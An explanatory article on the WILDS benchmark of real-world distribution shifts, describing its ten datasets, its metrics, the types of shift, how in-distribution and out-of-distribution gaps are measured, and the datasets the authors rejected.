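# WILDS: a benchmark of distribution shifts taken from real deployments

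## What WILDS is and why it was built

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for testing how well machine-learning models perform when the data they are used on differ from their training data. In a typical case from wildlife monitoring, ecologists use a trained classifier to identify the animals in photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The classifier does well on new pictures from the cameras that supplied its training data, but much worse on pictures from new cameras set up elsewhere.

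Pictures from a new camera trap differ from the familiar ones in light, colour, camera angle and background vegetation, and in how often each species appears. Each trap photographs the same background every time and tends to capture the same species. A model can therefore do well on familiar traps partly by learning which species goes with which background. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who introduced the benchmark in *WILDS*, think this likely, but they offer it only as a possible explanation and did not isolate it in an experiment.

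This problem is called distribution shift, which means that the training data and the data in use come from different distributions. A distribution determines how often each kind of input and label occurs. Each camera trap is a domain, meaning an identified source of data whose examples resemble each other. In other applications, the domain is a hospital, a user, or a year and a region. A model can have good in-distribution (ID) performance, measured on new photographs from the training traps, but poor out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, measured on photographs from new traps.

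The usual way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input x with its correct label y, ERM looks for the model f that minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y), where ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. If a patch of vegetation helps predict the species at the training camera traps, relying on it lowers the average loss, and the formula has no term for the camera that would penalize this.

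### Who built it

Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa of Stanford University are joint first authors of the WILDS paper, which has 23 authors. The team's conference slides, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, list nine institutions: Stanford, Berkeley, Cornell, Caltech, the University of Tokyo, the University of Saskatchewan, Microsoft Research, the French agricultural research institute INRAE and the drug-discovery company Recursion. Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation funded the project.

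The team spans many institutions because it sought out people who deal with distribution shift in their own work. Machine-learning researchers mostly use datasets where shift is not an issue, while people in ecology, pathology or crop science run into it whenever they try to use a model on new data. Several of these people became co-authors. Sara Beery of Caltech had published an earlier study of classifiers failing at new camera traps and the competition dataset that WILDS adapts. Etienne David of INRAE had led the collection of the wheat images. Berton Earnshaw and Imran Haque came from Recursion, whose automated laboratory in Salt Lake City produced the cell images. The paper also thanks outside advisers, including Christopher Yeh and Jianmo Ni, who led work on the datasets behind the poverty-mapping and product-review tasks.

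WILDS includes only datasets whose distribution shift clearly harmed a standard model. Besides providing data, the experts helped Koh and colleagues choose the training and test splits and the evaluation metrics. For example, their input affected the metric for the camera-trap task. A classifier could get a respectable average accuracy from common animals and empty frames alone, but conservationists often most need to count endangered species, which are rare. WILDS therefore scores the task with macro F1, which computes the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for each species and averages the results, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one.

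### Why existing tests seemed insufficient

By 2020 researchers had many tests for distribution shift, but in most of the popular ones the shift was artificial. ImageNet-C adds noise and blur to the photographs of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits. Waterbirds cuts objects out of their pictures and places them on new backgrounds. Other tests leave the pictures unaltered but combine datasets that have little in common. In PACS, a model trained only on cartoons and other stylized images has to recognize photographs, and another common test trains on MNIST's handwritten digits and tests on digits from street signs. Still other tests split a single dataset along an artificial line. DeepFashion Remixed, for example, restricts the training photographs to one camera viewpoint and tests on the rest.

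Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these tests have an advantage, because the experimenter knows what changed. If only the background of a picture is different, the background explains any fall in accuracy, and a researcher can study that effect by itself. At a new camera trap, several things change at once, and it is hard to tell which of them lowered accuracy.

Success on a manufactured shift may not carry over to deployment. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings to support this. Taori and colleagues (2020) and Djolonga and colleagues (2020) found that models that withstand image corruptions can still fail when moved from one dataset to another. Xie and colleagues (2020) found that a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently harmed it on real satellite images. A developer who picks a training method by its score on corrupted photographs may therefore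 pick one that makes a satellite model less reliable.

This evidence shows only that robustness to synthetic shifts need not carry over to real ones, and the WILDS paper claims no more than that. Sometimes it does carry over. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) showed that adding artificial blur during training improved performance on photographs with real blur, which is unsurprising because the artificial blur closely imitated the real kind. But a developer seldom knows in advance whether the imitation is close enough, and can find out only by testing on the real shift. Koh and colleagues therefore present WILDS as a complement to synthetic tests.

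Even a dataset of real photographs can be split unrealistically between training and testing. The paper's example is a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on night-time ones. No sensible developer would collect training data for a car that way. By contrast, developers of medical models routinely train on data from a few hospitals and then deploy at others.

Older datasets with natural shifts existed for tasks such as sentiment analysis, land-cover classification and part-of-speech tagging. They had largely fallen out of use, partly because they were tiny by modern standards. Some better candidates, such as retinal scans from diabetic patients, were not public, for privacy or commercial reasons. WILDS set out to provide large, public datasets with training and test data that differ as they would in deployment.

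The data splits in WILDS are more realistic than the tasks, which are somewhat simplified. Ecologists usually want to know how many individuals of a species live in an area, and identifying the animal in each photograph is only a step towards that. The cell images keep only three of the original six colour channels and a small central crop, to make them easier to download and train on.

### The ten datasets

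The datasets range from about 6,500 wheat images to about 540,000 product reviews, and their domains range in number from five hospitals to about 120,000 families of molecules. Koh and colleagues sort the datasets by type of shift. In a shift to unseen domains, the test domains are absent from the training data. In a subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in the training data but in different proportions, and the model is judged by its results on the group where it does worst. In a hybrid, the test domains are new and the model must also do well on particular groups.

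| Dataset | Input | Label to predict | Domain | Type of shift | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | camera-trap photo | animal species | camera trap | unseen domains | macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | patch of a tissue slide | tumour or no tumour | hospital | unseen domains | average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells | genetic treatment | experimental batch | unseen domains | average accuracy |
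| OGB-MolPCBA | molecule, as a graph | results of 128 assays | molecular scaffold | unseen domains | average precision, averaged over assays |
| GlobalWheat | overhead photo of a wheat field | boxes around wheat heads | imaging session (place, time, sensor) | unseen domains | detection accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | online comment | toxic or not | demographic groups mentioned | subpopulation | worst-group accuracy |
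| FMoW | satellite image | building or land use | year and region | hybrid | accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | satellite image | index of household assets | country; urban or rural | hybrid | lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | product review | star rating, 1 to 5 | user | hybrid | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Python code | next token | code repository | hybrid | accuracy on class and method names |

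Six of the ten metrics give extra weight to cases that a plain average would obscure: rare species, the demographic group with the worst results, the region with the worst results, whichever of urban or rural areas has worse results, users for whom the model performs poorly, and class and method names in code.

Four of the datasets need only a short description.

- **RxRx1.** Recursion ran the same experiment in 51 batches, using short strands of RNA to suppress particular genes in human cells, and the model must recognize which of 1,139 treatments (no treatment is one of them) the cells received in a batch it has never seen, although small differences in temperature, humidity or reagents also alter how the cells look.
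- **OGB-MolPCBA.** This dataset comes directly from the Open Graph Benchmark, an earlier collection for learning on graphs, and it tests predictions of biological activity on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds, or structural types, because the molecules a drug developer wants to screen are far more varied than those any laboratory has measured.
- **GlobalWheat.** The model learns to find the grain-bearing heads of wheat plants in European fields and then has to find them in Australia and North America, where the wheat varieties, planting density and cameras differ.
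- **Py150.** The model completes Python code from GitHub repositories that were not in its training set, and its score counts only class and method names because programmers mostly use completion for those, whereas accuracy over all tokens would chiefly reward it for punctuation and other easy guesses.

The wheat task is the only one in which the model has to locate objects, so it needs its own definition of accuracy. A predicted box matches a true one if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. The accuracy for an image is the number of matched heads divided by the total of matched heads, missed heads and false detections. The evaluation averages this accuracy over the images in each session and then over sessions, because some sessions have more than ten times as many images as others. The threshold of one half is deliberately lenient because the stem and bristles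 make it hard to say exactly where a wheat head ends.

### The software and the later releases

The datasets come with an open-source Python package built on PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. One command downloads a dataset and divides it into the official training, validation and test sets. Each example consists of an input, a label and metadata, which includes the domain, such as the camera or hospital. According to WILDS's *get started* page, a helper object called a Grouper uses the metadata to form whatever groups the user chooses, so a researcher can group satellite images by region, year or both.

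The package offers two ways to draw training examples. The standard loader shuffles the whole training set and suits ERM. The group loader first picks a few groups, then takes a fixed number of examples from each. By default, it picks groups with equal probability, so a group with few examples appears as often as one with many. This changes what the model learns even without a special training method.

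A single evaluation call returns every metric the paper reports for that dataset. Example scripts supply a default model for each task, so researchers can compare training methods using the same data, network and scoring. According to the WILDS package page, one ERM run takes an estimated two to fifteen hours, depending on the dataset, on a single NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Sagawa (2020), in *WILDS v1.0 Release*, announced the first version on 14 December 2020 with seven datasets. Version 1.1 added Py150 and made most of the other datasets faster to train on. The WILDS announcement warned that some of the changes would disrupt experiments already under way, so results from the first version may not match later ones. The benchmark had ten datasets by the time Koh and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021.

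Version 2.0, released on 12 December 2021, mainly added 14.5 million unlabeled examples from the same underlying sources as the labeled data (Koh, 2021, *WILDS v2.0 Release*). They cover eight of the datasets; according to the WILDS release notes, RxRx1 and Py150 received none. The update kept the labeled training, validation and test sets and the metrics identical (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*), so scores from the ten-dataset version of 2021 remain directly comparable with later ones. The maintainers have since moved most of the data to Hugging Face, with the same contents and splits. They no longer actively maintain the public leaderboard, so readers have to look up a recent method's WILDS results in the paper that proposes it.

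## Deciding which kind of shift a deployment faces

Before choosing a metric or a training method, a developer needs to know whether the training data include examples from the places, people or periods in which the model will work. Koh and colleagues make this question precise by treating all the data as a mixture of D domains. Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d over inputs and labels. The training and test data draw on the same set of distributions in different proportions:

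P^train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d

P^test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d

The weights q_d are shares that sum to one. If a hospital supplies 30% of the training images, its training weight is 0.3. If the model will never run there, its test weight is zero. The training domains are those with a positive training weight, D^train = {d : q_d^train > 0}, and the test domains are those with a positive test weight, D^test = {d : q_d^test > 0}. The paper prints q^test in both definitions, but the first must be a misprint for q^train, because otherwise the two sets would be identical and no test domain could be unseen in training.

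In a shift to unseen domains, training and test share no domains (D^train ∩ D^test = ∅). In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training (D^test ⊆ D^train), but the domain weights differ (q^test ≠ q^train).

Authors use these terms differently. Koh and colleagues call both kinds "domain shift", while many writers use that term only for a move to domains absent from training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, uses "subpopulation shift" more broadly than WILDS does. One of its four types involves attributes with no training examples, which WILDS would treat as a shift to unseen domains. When comparing results across papers, checking which domains the training set contained is safer than relying on the term a paper uses.

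### What known groups guarantee

Suppose a trained model has error rate e_d on domain d. If the test data mixes the known domains in proportions q_d^test, the model's error is Σ_d q_d^test e_d. This is a weighted average of the domain errors, so it cannot exceed the error on the worst domain, whatever the proportions are. The developer can estimate this limit before deployment because labeled examples from every domain are already available.

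For example, a model might have 95% accuracy on a group that makes up 90% of the data and 60% on a second group that makes up the remaining 10%. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. Accuracy falls to 77.5% if the two groups are equally common in use, and to 63.5% if the second group grows to 90% of the data. The lowest accuracy any mixture can produce is 60%, when every example comes from the second group.

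A second model might have 92% accuracy on the larger group and 80% on the smaller. Its average accuracy is 90.8% at the training proportions, slightly below the first model's, but it still averages 86% when the two groups are the same size. The first model has the higher average only when the smaller group makes up less than about 13% of the data. A developer who cannot predict the proportions therefore has good reason to prefer the second model.

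Yang and colleagues write the same idea as a training objective, taken from earlier work by Sagawa and others. The model with the lowest error under its worst mixture of groups is also the model with the lowest error on its worst group, because the worst mixture puts all its weight on that group.

The guarantee assumes that each group's distribution stays the same, so it covers a growing share of patients from one hospital but not a new scanner at that hospital. The estimate also needs enough data. With 100 labeled examples from the smaller group, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The argument works for accuracy and other averages over individual examples, but not for correlations. If a model overestimates household wealth in either cities or villages and underestimates it in the other, its predictions can correlate well with wealth within each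 group but poorly when the two are pooled.

No such limit exists for unseen domains. If a third group appears that was absent from training, the model's accuracy on it could be 90% or 30%, and the figures of 95% and 60% rule out neither. Theorists need further information to bound the error. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) follows an established approach that bounds a model's error in a new domain using its error in the old one and a measure of how far the two distributions differ. This measure is difficult for a developer to obtain because it depends on the new domain. Unlabeled images from a new hospital show how its images differ, but they do not show whether similar-looking tissue has the same diagnosis there.

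In practice, the developer tests on domains held out from training and assumes that future domains will resemble them. This assumption is more convincing for WILDS's 323 camera traps, which the benchmark divides at random between training and evaluation, than for its five hospitals. More images from the same hospitals would not help much, since they would still show only five ways in which hospitals can differ.

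### The usual metric for each kind

When the test domains are unseen, Koh and colleagues typically aim for the lowest average error. A developer who does not know which hospitals will buy a product cannot say which group needs protection, but the average error over held-out hospitals is a reasonable estimate of the error at new ones. A low average can still hide one hospital where the model fails badly.

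For a subpopulation shift, the usual goal is to maximize worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the test domain where the model does worst. The developer can name every group in this kind of shift, and average accuracy would mostly reflect the groups that are common in the data.

Worst-group accuracy should not be the only measure. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. A diagnostic model with higher worst-group accuracy could therefore find more of the sick patients in a poorly served group but also wrongly diagnose more healthy people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which worst-group accuracy does not measure.

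### Questions about the deployment

Koh and colleagues suggest three practical considerations for choosing between the two settings.

The type of domain often determines which kind of shift a deployment faces. If the domains are time periods, the model will always face periods later than those in its training data. If they are demographic groups, the training data usually contain some examples of each, and the concern is that some groups are rare.

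The kind of shift also depends on which domains the developer can collect data from. Patient data from many hospitals and household surveys from many countries are hard to obtain, so developers often have to train on a few domains and hope that the model works elsewhere. If they can collect data from every domain, they can turn an unseen-domain problem into a subpopulation shift. The model's accuracy on the worst group is then a lower limit on its accuracy for any mix of those domains.

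New domains may keep appearing after training ends. Customers sign up for a shopping site and ecologists install new cameras, so even a complete collection of today's domains will soon have gaps.

The kind of shift depends on the planned use, so two deployments with the same training data can face different shifts. A hospital chain that trains a model on patients from all its hospitals and uses it only there mainly faces changes in the proportions of domains already in the training data. A company that trains on the same patients but sells the model to other hospitals faces unseen domains.

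It also helps to ask whether the operator will know each example's domain when the model is in use. An operator normally knows which continent a satellite image shows, so the model can take the continent as an extra input. But the operator may not know a user's demographic group, and the usual formulation of subpopulation shift assumes that the model does not receive it. Knowing the identity of an unseen domain does not help by itself, because the model has learned nothing about that domain.

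Sometimes group labels are missing from the validation data too, so a developer cannot compute worst-group accuracy when selecting a model. Yang and colleagues tested substitutes on six datasets. On average, selecting by accuracy on the worst class gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 percentage points below that of the ideal choice, while selecting by overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. Selecting by worst-class accuracy requires no extra labels, since a labeled classification dataset already includes the classes.

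### Cases that do not fit neatly

A test domain may be present in the training data but extremely rare. Suppose it supplies 100 of 100,000 training examples. This is a subpopulation shift by definition, and the worst-group limit applies, but ordinary training may largely ignore the domain because it has only a thousandth of the weight in the average loss. A held-out set of 10,000 examples drawn in the same proportions would contain about ten from this domain, and an accuracy of 60% on ten examples has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. Collecting more labeled examples from the domain is usually the sensible response. If that is impossible, the developer should be as cautious as with an unseen domain.

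Overlapping groups cause a different problem. The online comments in WILDS can mention several of eight demographic identities at once, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge departs slightly from their framework. For example, 1,000 comments might mention one identity and 1,000 another, with 100 comments mentioning both. If the model classifies 780 of the other 900 comments in each group correctly but only 20 of the shared 100, its accuracy is 80% for each group and 20% for the overlap. In a discussion where every comment mentions both identities, accuracy would be far below the worst-group figure of 80%. Treating every combination as a separate group would make worst-group accuracy a lower bound again, but eight identities give 256 combinations, many of them probably too rare to measure.

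New users are unseen domains, but a company may also care about the users for whom its model performs worst. WILDS therefore treats its product-review task as a hybrid shift and scores a model by its accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. With many users and a limited number of reviews from each, the lowest single score would depend heavily on chance. The 10th percentile is steadier, but it is still an estimate from a sample of users and doesn't guarantee the accuracy for any particular new user.

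In the satellite land-use task, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, and both sets cover the same five regions. This is a subpopulation shift if region is the domain and a shift to unseen domains if year is the domain. WILDS treats both as domains and measures accuracy in the worst region on the later images. Worst-region accuracy before 2013 would not be a lower bound on accuracy in 2016, because new construction may have changed how that region looks from above.

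This case also shows why testing each shift separately can mislead. In the land-use task, Koh and colleagues found a difference in performance between regions only when they also tested across time. In poverty mapping, testing on unseen countries widened the performance gap between urban and rural areas. In the review task, however, differences in performance between users were similar whether or not the users were new. Developers cannot tell in advance which pattern will occur, so they should test the combination of shifts they expect in use.

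### What changed inside the domain

Sorting a deployment by seen and unseen domains leaves open how a new domain differs from the old ones. Statisticians use a separate set of terms for this, where P(X) is the distribution of inputs, P(Y) that of labels, and P(Y|X) the probability of each label given an input. As *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sets out the main categories, they are:

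- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change but P(Y|X) stays the same, as when a new camera produces darker pictures of the same animals.
- **Label shift.** The labels change in frequency but P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of hospitals with different disease rates where the disease has the same symptoms.
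- **Concept shift.** P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer, for instance after doctors revise a treatment protocol.

The categories overlap. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. For example, an ambiguous symptom is more likely to indicate a disease where that disease is more common. Real shifts also combine categories, as at a new camera trap, and according to the healthcare paper, a remedy designed for one type cannot deal with a compound shift.

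In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that existing benchmarks, including WILDS, focus only on changes in the inputs, and that their findings may not hold when P(Y|X) changes. A single model may serve two places well if only the inputs differ between them. But if the same input has different correct answers in the two places, a model that cannot tell the places apart has to do worse in one of them.

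Liu and colleagues studied five tabular datasets, with rows of features such as age, education and occupation, to see which type of shift occurs in practice. They used a decomposition by Cai and colleagues (2023) that compares accuracy in two places or periods on inputs common to both. A loss of accuracy on these shared inputs points to a change in P(Y|X), and the remaining loss comes from a change in the inputs. Liu and colleagues analyzed 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and for over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80% for losses "primarily" due to such changes, without stating the cut-off.

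In one of their cases, the diagnosis led to a remedy. A model trained on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 lost about ten points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly because P(Y|X) had changed. The change was largest among educated people in fields such as business and teaching. Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered, since Spanish predominates in Puerto Rico, so they added a measure of English proficiency to the inputs, and the loss shrank to about two points. The same feature made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota. They also found that adding 250 labeled examples from the group with the largest change helped more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico.

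Wang, Liu and colleagues enlarged the study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025), testing 45 methods on eight tabular datasets. Changes in P(Y|X) were again the most common type of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

These experiments used tabular data, and WILDS has no tabular dataset, so they don't show that WILDS has the same problem. Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(Y|X) to be less common in vision and language, where a picture or text usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, likewise contrast tabular data with images, where changes in the inputs dominate. Some WILDS tasks could be exceptions. Two customers can write equally favourable reviews and give different numbers of stars, and similar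 houses may indicate different levels of wealth in different countries. For the other tasks, the criticism is best read as a warning against applying WILDS results to tabular data such as medical or financial records.

Yang and colleagues make a related point about shifts between groups. They distinguish four basic types, which often occur together:

- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute such as the background goes with a label in training but not in testing.
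- **Attribute imbalance.** Some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance.** Some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalization.** Some attributes in the test data never appear in training.

"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" reports results from more than 10,000 trained models. Existing methods improved worst-group accuracy over ERM fairly consistently under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly at all under attribute imbalance, and they reduced it under attribute generalization, where some attributes are absent from training. Retraining only a network's final classification layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 8.1% under spurious correlations and 11.9% under class imbalance, but did not change it under attribute imbalance and lowered it by 0.4% under attribute generalization.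 Balancing the data while the network learned its features gave a gain of 1.1% under attribute imbalance and none elsewhere. A developer who knows only that the groups' proportions will change therefore can't tell whether rebalancing will help.

Diagnosing the type of shift usually requires some labeled data from the new setting. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method that first tests whether any subgroup has suffered a large loss of performance, then tests whether a change in particular inputs or in their relation to the outcome can explain it. In an entirely unseen domain, this diagnosis has to wait until someone labels a sample. Even a small sample can be worth labeling. Liu and colleagues found that using target data to select among trained models substantially improved several methods, while selecting by worst-group accuracy on the original data made little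 difference.

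## Choosing the data and checking that the shift causes the drop

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if it met three criteria. Standard models had to perform much worse under the shift than without it. The task, the metric and the split between training and test data had to reflect a real use of machine learning. The training data also had to contain information that could help a model perform better under the shift, which they call potential leverage.

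The last criterion is needed because no training method can prepare a model for an arbitrary change. Every WILDS dataset therefore has several training domains, and each example is labeled with its domain. The wheat images for training come from 18 sessions in five European countries and cover every growth stage in the dataset, so a model can at least learn that wheat varies in appearance. The cell images for training come from 33 batches, and nearly every batch includes every treatment, so a model can compare the same treatment under different laboratory conditions. Some medical data lack this kind of variation. If a hospital abruptly changes how it carries out a procedure, its older records may not show what the new ones will look like.

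To judge whether a dataset is realistic, Koh and colleagues look separately at the data, the task with its metric, and the split.

The data are realistic if someone could plausibly collect them, including the domain labels, in a real application. This depends on who will use the model: scans from the newest equipment are realistic for a well-funded hospital but perhaps not for a clinic with older machines. The task is realistic if someone needs the answer. Koh and colleagues criticize UCI Adult, a popular fairness dataset, because predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 is not a real application. The metric is realistic if a higher score means a more useful model. The split is realistic if it could arise in deployment. In the example of the pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs, only the split is unrealistic, because the photographs are genuine and the task is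 useful.

### Why a low score on new domains is ambiguous

A wheat detector trained on images from Europe had an accuracy of 77.1% on new images from the same European sessions and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America. The drop could have happened because the model had never seen wheat from those places, or because those images are harder. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where plants grow close together, and farmers in some regions plant more densely, so a detector trained on the Australian and North American fields might have struggled with them too.

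Let S(A→B) be the score of a model trained on distribution A and tested on distribution B. The usual ID-OOD gap is S(train→train) − S(train→test), which splits into two parts:

S(train→train) − S(train→test) = [S(test→test) − S(train→test)] + [S(train→train) − S(test→test)]

The effect of the shift is S(test→test) − S(train→test), the loss from training on the wrong distribution. The rest of the usual gap, S(train→train) − S(test→test), is the difference in difficulty between the old data and the new. The usual gap is therefore larger than the effect of the shift when the new data are harder, and smaller when they are easier, in which case it can hide the effect completely.

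For this reason, Koh and colleagues argue that an in-distribution comparison should keep the test data fixed and change only the training data. They could not always do this, and the paper describes five comparisons with different compromises.

### Five ways to measure in-distribution performance

The test-to-test comparison measures S(test→test) directly. A researcher trains a second model on data from the new domains and tests both models on the same examples. The second model needs as much training data as the first, because with less it would be weaker and the gap would look too small. Few projects have that many labeled examples from new domains. In WILDS the training set takes up most of the available data, so none of the ten datasets uses this comparison.

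The mixed-to-test comparison needs fewer new labels. The researcher moves part of the test data into the training set, takes out a similar number of the old training examples, and tests on what is left. For the wheat data, Koh and colleagues divided each of the 21 test sessions in half at random. One half, about 714 images, replaced roughly a quarter of the 2,943 training images, and the other 720 images served as the test set. The model trained on the mixture had an accuracy of 63.3%, and the model trained only on European images had 49.6%. (One caption in the paper places some of these test images in Africa, but its list of sessions shows that they come from Australia and North America.)

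Both models were tested on the same 720 images, so image difficulty cannot explain the 13.7-point difference between them. That difference is about half of the 27.5-point drop from the European score of 77.1% to 49.6%. Most of the other half probably comes from harder images, although the mixed model may also have seen too few pictures from the new regions to perform as well as it could on them. It had to learn both kinds of wheat, whereas a test-to-test model would have to learn only one, so the mixed-to-test gap may understate the effect of the shift. However, the comparison also shows whether one model can perform well on both distributions. If no model of a given type can, a better way of training that type is unlikely to help.

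The effect of the shift also varied greatly between sessions. At Saskatoon in Canada, the European model scored 77.1%, only 1.2 points below the mixed model. In a session at Maricopa, Arizona, it scored 17.9%, compared with 48.9% for the mixed model. The Maricopa photographs have strong contrast and many wheat heads hidden under leaves, which made them hard even for the mixed model. Four sessions in Kansas all had gaps of about 20 to 24 points despite differences in growth stage, so growth stage is probably not the main cause. Three sessions in Mexico, held at one site within six days and with the same type of sensor, had gaps of 17.9, 2.3 and 15.1 points. Each of these gaps was measured on 30 to 39 test images, so chance may explain part of the variation. Koh and colleagues could not identify what causes the drop.

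In the usual comparison, called train-to-train, a researcher tests one model on held-out data from the training domains and on data from the new domains. This needs no extra model or new training labels, but it does not control for differences in difficulty. It is most convincing when a dataset has many domains and the test domains are chosen at random, because then neither set should be harder overall. The camera-trap and code-repository data meet this condition, but the tumour data, which come from only five hospitals, do not. For the tumour data, Koh and colleagues also ran a mixed-to-test check with a single slide from the new hospital and found a smaller but still substantial drop.

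When the OOD score measures performance on a poorly served group, the average comparison uses the model's average over all the data as the ID score. Koh and colleagues use this comparison for online comments and product reviews, where individual groups are too small to train on separately. For example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black identity. Some groups may be harder for reasons unrelated to their share of the training data, perhaps because annotators disagree more about comments that mention them.

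Even at the 10th percentile, chance also widens the gap from average accuracy when each user's score rests on only a few reviews. On Yelp reviews, which the team considered and rejected, the model's accuracy was 71.5% on average and 56.0% for the user at the 10th percentile. Random variation alone would have lowered the 10th-percentile accuracy to 60.1%. The test included 25 reviews per user, so 56% and 60% differ by a single review.

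In a random split, researchers shuffle all the data together before dividing them into training and test sets. WILDS uses this split for molecules, to stay consistent with earlier work on the Open Graph Benchmark. A mixed-to-test comparison was impossible there because each structural family in the official test set contains only one molecule. The shuffled and official test sets could differ in difficulty, although their proportions of positive labels are similar. Many molecules in the shuffled test set also belong to structural families that are absent from the training set, so the "in-distribution" test is partly out-of-distribution. Koh and colleagues therefore think the true gap is probably larger than they report.

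All the comparisons have a small bias because the team chose each model's settings for good OOD performance and reused them for the ID model. The ID scores are therefore slightly lower than they could have been.

### The ten gaps

The scores below are averages over at least three training runs with ERM. All are on a scale of 0 to 100 except PovertyMap's correlations.

| Dataset | Metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
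|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | average accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | average precision | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | accuracy averaged over sessions | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
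| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | lower of urban and rural correlations | mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy | average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | accuracy on class and method names | train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The last column doesn't give a fair ranking of the datasets because its gaps are measured in different ways. The tumour gap of 22.9 points is a train-to-train figure, while the wheat gap of 13.7 is a mixed-to-test figure. Measured train-to-train on the full test set, the wheat gap is 25.9 points, larger than the tumour gap. The largest gap in the table, 36.2 points for online comments, is the difference between the average over all comments and the result for the worst of 16 groups, and some difference between the two is normal for any model.

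The metrics also differ. A ten-point drop in macro F1 is not equivalent to a ten-point drop in accuracy, and neither converts into a drop in correlation. Even when two datasets both use accuracy, the size of the drop relative to the ID score matters. The cell-image model lost 9.9 points, a quarter of its ID accuracy, while the code model lost 7.5 points, a tenth of its ID accuracy.

The evidence that the shift itself causes the drop is strongest for the four mixed-to-test datasets (cells, wheat, land use and poverty), where the test examples stayed the same. It is also good for camera traps and code, where domains were assigned at random. For the two datasets with an average comparison, the table shows that some groups or users get much worse results than the average, which is a problem whatever the cause, but it doesn't show how much better a model could do for them.

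### The candidates that Koh and colleagues rejected

An appendix to the WILDS paper describes five sources of data that the team examined and left out. They failed for different reasons.

A classifier trained on New York stop-and-frisk records performed very differently across racial groups, but the shift did not cause the differences. Police officers had stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task was to predict whether each person had one, using 29 facts known before the stop, such as whether a radio call had prompted it. Koh and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012. They set its threshold so that it found 60% of the weapons. Among the stops it flagged, officers found a weapon on 36.2% of white pedestrians, 18.3% of Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% of Black pedestrians.

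Koh and colleagues tested whether the model did badly on Black pedestrians because it was trained mostly on other people. In a test-to-test comparison with 155,929 stops in each training set, training only on Black pedestrians did not help, and the figure for them went from 13.5% to 13.1%. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the worst results, did not help either (7.5% against 7.4%). Black and Hispanic people also made up more than 90% of the stops, so they were not underrepresented in the data. More likely, the recorded facts are less useful for predicting who carries a weapon in some groups, possibly because biased policing affected whom officers stopped and what they wrote down. The team opposes stop-and-frisk, including any version improved by machine learning, and studied the records only as an example of data from real policing.

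Models showed almost no drop in accuracy on the driving photographs of BDD100K. The task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, buses and traffic lights, appeared in each picture. A model trained on a mixture of day and night pictures was 87.1% accurate on a similar mixture and 89.7% accurate on pictures taken outside daylight hours. A model trained on pictures from New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California. Earlier researchers had found that night-time pictures from the same source reduced performance when a model had to outline objects or draw boxes around them. Koh and colleagues suggest that their task was too easy, since a pair of tail lights is enough to reveal a car but not to locate its edges. Whether a shift does harm can therefore depend on the task as much as on the images. Both tests were train-to-train comparisons, so easier pictures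 in the shifted sets could have hidden a modest loss.

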